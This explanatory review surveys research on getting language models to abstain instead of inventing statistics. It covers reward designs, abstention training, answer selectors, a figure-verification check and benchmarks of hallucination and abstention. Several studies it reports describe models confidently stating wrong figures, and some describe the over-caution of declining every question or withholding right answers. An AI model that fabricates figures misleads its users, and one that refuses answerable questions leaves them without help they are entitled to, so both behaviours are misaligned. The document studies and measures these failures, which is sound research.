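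In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that models responded even less to penalties on exam questions. They varied the stated penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points, with no penalty for abstaining, and the models still answered almost everything. Telling the models to use their own stated confidence when deciding whether to answer hardly helped. When a program made that decision from the stated confidence instead, GPT-5-mini's average score on a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more rose from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. All ten models still scored below zero, the score for declining every question, because they stated too much confidence in wrong answers.

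The wording of the instruction also matters. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that a prompt written for GPT-4o had little effect on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on less than 5% of multiple-choice questions until the required confidence reached 80%. Of 20 paraphrases tested, 13 produced abstention rates above 80% when the prompt required complete confidence. A developer therefore has to test an instruction again on each new model.

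### Training on "I don't know"

Developers can also fine-tune a model on examples in which the right reply is an abstention. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, tested a version of this method, called R-Tuning. They sampled 256 answers to each training question, and if none was right, they replaced the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know". They compared this with reinforcement learning under a three-way reward:

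- right answer: +1
- abstention: 0
- wrong answer: −1

The table gives closed-book results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over four sets of general questions, in percent.

| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 14.8 | 53.1 |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 24.8 | 0.0 | 75.2 |
| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" labels | 19.9 | 46.6 | 33.5 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7 | 0.0 | 63.3 |
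| Three-way reward | 31.0 | 48.5 | 20.5 |

The three-way reward cut wrong answers by more than half and lowered accuracy by about one point. The labels also reduced wrong answers, but they lowered accuracy by 12 points and made the model decline questions far outside the training material. The original model solved 83% of a set of mathematics problems. The model trained with labels declined 91% of them, while the model trained with the three-way reward declined 3% and solved 85%.

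A right-or-wrong reward discourages abstaining whenever any of the model's replies to a question is right. The three-way reward often encourages it, because an abstention scores above average whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. For example, if one of eight replies is right, four are wrong and three are abstentions, the average score is (1 − 4)/8 = −0.375. The abstentions score 0, so training makes them more likely. If all eight replies are wrong, they all score −1 and the model learns nothing from them, so it must already abstain occasionally for this training to work.

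Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, in a test where the model could read retrieved documents. When they raised it from −0.5 to 0, the model gave 7.5 fewer wrong answers and 1.1 fewer right ones per 100 questions. When they raised it again to 0.5, the model gave only 3.6 fewer wrong answers and 6.1 fewer right ones.

Small models can react much more sharply. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on medical questions with four possible answers, giving 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. If an abstention scores r, answering gives a higher average score only when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. The table shows the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions after training.

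| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Granite, 2 billion parameters | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

A blind guess among four answers is right 25% of the time, so a model never has a reason to abstain when the reward for abstaining is −0.5. When the reward was 0.3, Granite declined every question. This improved its score, because it had been right on only 47% of the questions, for an average of −0.06 points. Qwen became more selective, but the test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

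Granite had the opposite problem on open-ended mathematics. It had almost never abstained before training, so there were few abstentions for the reward to reinforce, and it ended with 66% right, 34% wrong and no abstentions. When Jha and colleagues fine-tuned it before the reward training on medical examples, 30% of which had "I don't know" as the answer, it ended with 35% right and 26% wrong. They describe this as a good trade-off compared with the untrained model, but relative to the version trained on rewards alone, right answers fell by 31 percentage points and wrong answers by 8.

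A request for a literacy rate is open-ended too. If a model always answers such requests with a number, developers may need to show it examples of abstaining before rewards for abstaining can have any effect.

### Training the model or choosing among its answers

Instead of changing the model, developers can train a separate component to decide which of its answers to show. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared the two approaches in October 2026, using Qwen3-14B. They gave the model a confidence threshold τ in each prompt and scored its reply as follows:

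- right answer: 1 − τ
- abstention: 0
- wrong answer: −τ

This is the penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose, rescaled, so answering again pays only when the chance of being right is above τ.

For the first approach, they trained the model by reinforcement learning, using four variants and three runs of each. For the second, they trained a *selector* on 8,000 of the original model's answers to predict whether an answer was right. They adjusted its predictions to match actual accuracy on another 500 questions. The system showed an answer only if its predicted chance of being right was above the threshold τ. They compared this with a filter that needed less compute, which used the original model's judgement of each answer, adjusted in the same way.

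The table averages the results for thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85 on two trivia collections. "Wrong" is the share of the answers given that were wrong.

| Method | TriviaQA: answered | Wrong | Score | Natural Questions: answered | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Best reinforcement learning variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
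| Filter on the model's own judgement | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered 50% more questions than the filter and made fewer errors. Reinforcement learning made the model far more cautious than the prompt did, but results varied so much between runs that Terven and colleagues could not tell which variant was best. They trained each version on only 504 questions, so the result does not contradict the larger gains Wei and colleagues report. The selector was also faster to train, taking about 40 minutes per run compared with two hours, though it adds a scoring step to every answer.

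On Natural Questions, every method scored below a system that always abstains. The researchers had trained and adjusted the selector on TriviaQA alone. A selector trained on trivia could also fail on questions about statistics, so developers would need to adjust it with such questions.

The automatic grading made the scores look somewhat too low because it accepted only answers that matched a listed wording. In a reviewed sample of 150 replies, 40 that the program had marked wrong were correct. Fixing these errors raised the selector's score on Natural Questions to −0.004, which is too close to zero to tell whether the selector does better than abstaining.

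### Checking figures against a record

A program can also check a figure after the model has written it. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, a paper from the World Bank, proposes a check that works in four steps:

1. A program retrieves records from a database. Each has an identifier, an indicator, a place, a date, a value and a unit.
2. The model writes its answer and puts a tag around each figure with the identifier of the record it used.
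3. A separate program looks up that record and compares the two numbers under a rule chosen in advance, such as an exact match or rounding to one decimal.
4. The reader sees a mark of verification beside a figure that matches and a warning beside one that does not. A figure without a tag gets no mark.

In Solatorio's demonstration, the model wrote that the Philippine economy grew by 5.69% in 2024. The World Bank's record is 5.69201612823412%, so the answer was a fair rounding, but it failed because the rule required an exact match. An overly strict rule can therefore put warnings beside good figures. A rule that allows rounding to one decimal would accept 5.7%. Either rule would reject a fabricated 6.2%.

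A rule can also be too loose. Under Solatorio's rounding rule, the program rounds both numbers before comparing them. If it rounds to whole numbers and the database value rounds to 6%, it accepts 6.4% as well as 6%. Rounding only the database value would exclude 6.4%.

The display program adds the mark itself, so a model cannot get one by writing "verified" in its answer. But the check covers only the number. If the model wrote that Philippine *inflation* was 5.7% and tagged the growth record, the figure would still pass. The reader would have to open the record's details to notice the mistake.

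Proof-Carrying Numbers does not make a model say that a figure is missing. If the database has no literacy rate for district X, the model can still write 63.7% from memory, and the only warning is that the figure has no verification mark. A stricter display could hide untagged figures and show a message that the database has no value. This would make it more like StatGPT, which takes its numbers from the database.

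The check takes very little computing time, but it works only for figures in a structured database, not for those in a PDF table. Solatorio reports that tags appeared reasonably often in early experiments but gives no rate, and leaves the study of how readers respond to the marks for future work.

### Giving a less precise answer

A model that lacks the exact figure may still have useful information. In the invented example of district X, the model gave "in the sixties" a probability of 0.40. Suppose it also gives the fifties a probability of 0.15 and the seventies 0.25. The range from 50% to 80% then has a probability of 0.80. A model told to answer only above 75% confidence could give that range, labelled as an estimate. That range would be enough for someone who wants to know whether most people in the district can read.

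Models usually give ranges that are too narrow, so a developer would first have to widen them using questions with known answers. The label also has to stay with the number. In the study by Crane and colleagues, it was lost because a second model extracted only the figure.

A rule in Solatorio's protocol could enforce such labels. It can accept a figure within a set distance of the recorded one if the answer includes a word such as "about". With a 10% tolerance, "about 6%" would pass for Philippine growth because it falls between 5.12% and 6.26%. A plain "6%" would fail unless another rule allowed it. The rule works only if the database has the exact figure, and then the model could usually just give that figure.

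The rewards that Wei, Jha and Terven and their colleagues used do not encourage ranges, because they distinguish only between right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. A model trained this way gets the same reward for "between 50% and 80%" as for "I don't know". Developers could instead use the interval score to reward ranges.

### What caution costs, and how tests measure it

A model that always declines never fabricates a figure, so a useful test must also count the answers it gives up. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that have no definite answer. Some rest on a false premise or leave out a necessary detail, and others have no agreed answer. The benchmark measures two things:

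- *recall*, the share of questions requiring an abstention on which the model abstained
- *precision*, the share of the model's abstentions that were appropriate

The 20 models, from 2024 and early 2025, generally abstained with high precision but often low recall, so their main problem was answering when they should have abstained. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. In the two models compared with their original versions, training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. These models often expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer.

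On AbstentionBench, a system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall without much loss of precision. This looks better than the result for GPT-5 mini, which withheld half its right answers when allowed to decline. The difference probably lies in the questions. A false premise or missing detail is visible in the question itself, but nothing in a request for a district's literacy rate shows whether the model has learned the figure. The AbstentionBench result is therefore weak evidence about over-caution on obscure statistics.

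There are newer results for AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The company behind it, Artificial Analysis, reports two measures besides accuracy:

net score = percentage right − percentage wrong

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

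The second measure, the hallucination rate, is how often a model answers wrongly when it fails to give the right answer. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version that drops questions that had become too easy, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% right and a net score of 67. These figures imply that it gets about 12% wrong and abstains or answers partially on the other 9%. Its hallucination rate is therefore roughly 57%, so even the most accurate model guesses more often than it holds back when it lacks the answer.

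Two versions of Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 88% on the original questions, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The questions have changed, but hardly enough to explain so large a drop, so developers can evidently make a leading model much less likely to guess.

A low hallucination rate can also come from declining nearly everything. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, and on the earlier questions Artificial Analysis listed the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B at 1%. Suppose a cautious model gets 30 of 100 questions right and 3 wrong, and declines 67. Its hallucination rate is 3/70, or 4%, but its net score is 27. Claude makes four times as many errors but has a net score of 67.

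Which of these two is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If a wrong answer loses k points, the cautious model scores 30 − 3k and Claude scores 79 − 12k, so the cautious model scores higher when k is above about 5.4. The cautious model might suit someone who will publish a statistic without being able to check it, while someone looking for a first lead would prefer Claude.

Neither measure shows how many withheld answers would have been right. Measuring that requires forced guesses like those Zong and colleagues collected. AA-Omniscience also groups its questions into fields such as business, health and law, with no separate score for statistics, so a model's overall hallucination rate may not apply to questions about district literacy rates.

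### "I don't know" and "nobody has published this"

A model that declines to give a figure can still be wrong if its output states that nobody has published the figure when it is in a ministry's report. Each way of declining needs its own kind of evidence.

| Reply | What would support it |
|---|---|
| "I don't know the figure." | Low confidence in every possible value |
| "I searched these sources and did not find it." | A record of the search |
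| "This database has no such figure." | A correct query that returned nothing |
| "Nobody has published this figure." | A source that says so, or a thorough search of everywhere it could appear |

A closed-book model can normally support only the first. If the query was right, an empty result from StatGPT would support the third but not the fourth.

Most training does not teach a model to distinguish between not knowing a figure and knowing that none exists. Wei and colleagues give every uncertain reply a reward of 0, so a false claim that no figure exists gets the same reward as an honest "I don't know" if the grader counts it as uncertain. Terven and colleagues avoid this by accepting only the letters "IDK" as an abstention, but their system then cannot explain why it abstained.

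Researchers can at least record ordinary abstentions separately from claims that a question is unanswerable. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) uses a second model to label each reply as an answer, an ordinary abstention or a claim that the question is unanswerable. The last label applies "regardless of whether the question is actually answerable", so someone would still have to check whether the claim is true.

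The AbstentionBench results are somewhat encouraging, since models did best on questions with no known answer. But obscure figures are harder to judge. In PhantomBench, models treated rare names much like invented ones, so a model might say that a little-known district has no literacy rate when its training data just contained little about the place.

NaijaFacts would make a good test of whether models wrongly say that a statistic is unavailable, because official sources answer all its questions about Nigeria. Researchers could allow models to decline and count how often the models say that no figure exists, which would always be false. The test would also need questions about things that nobody has measured, such as the effect of Illingworth's poetry workshops on memory. Otherwise, a model could pass by never saying that a statistic does not exist.
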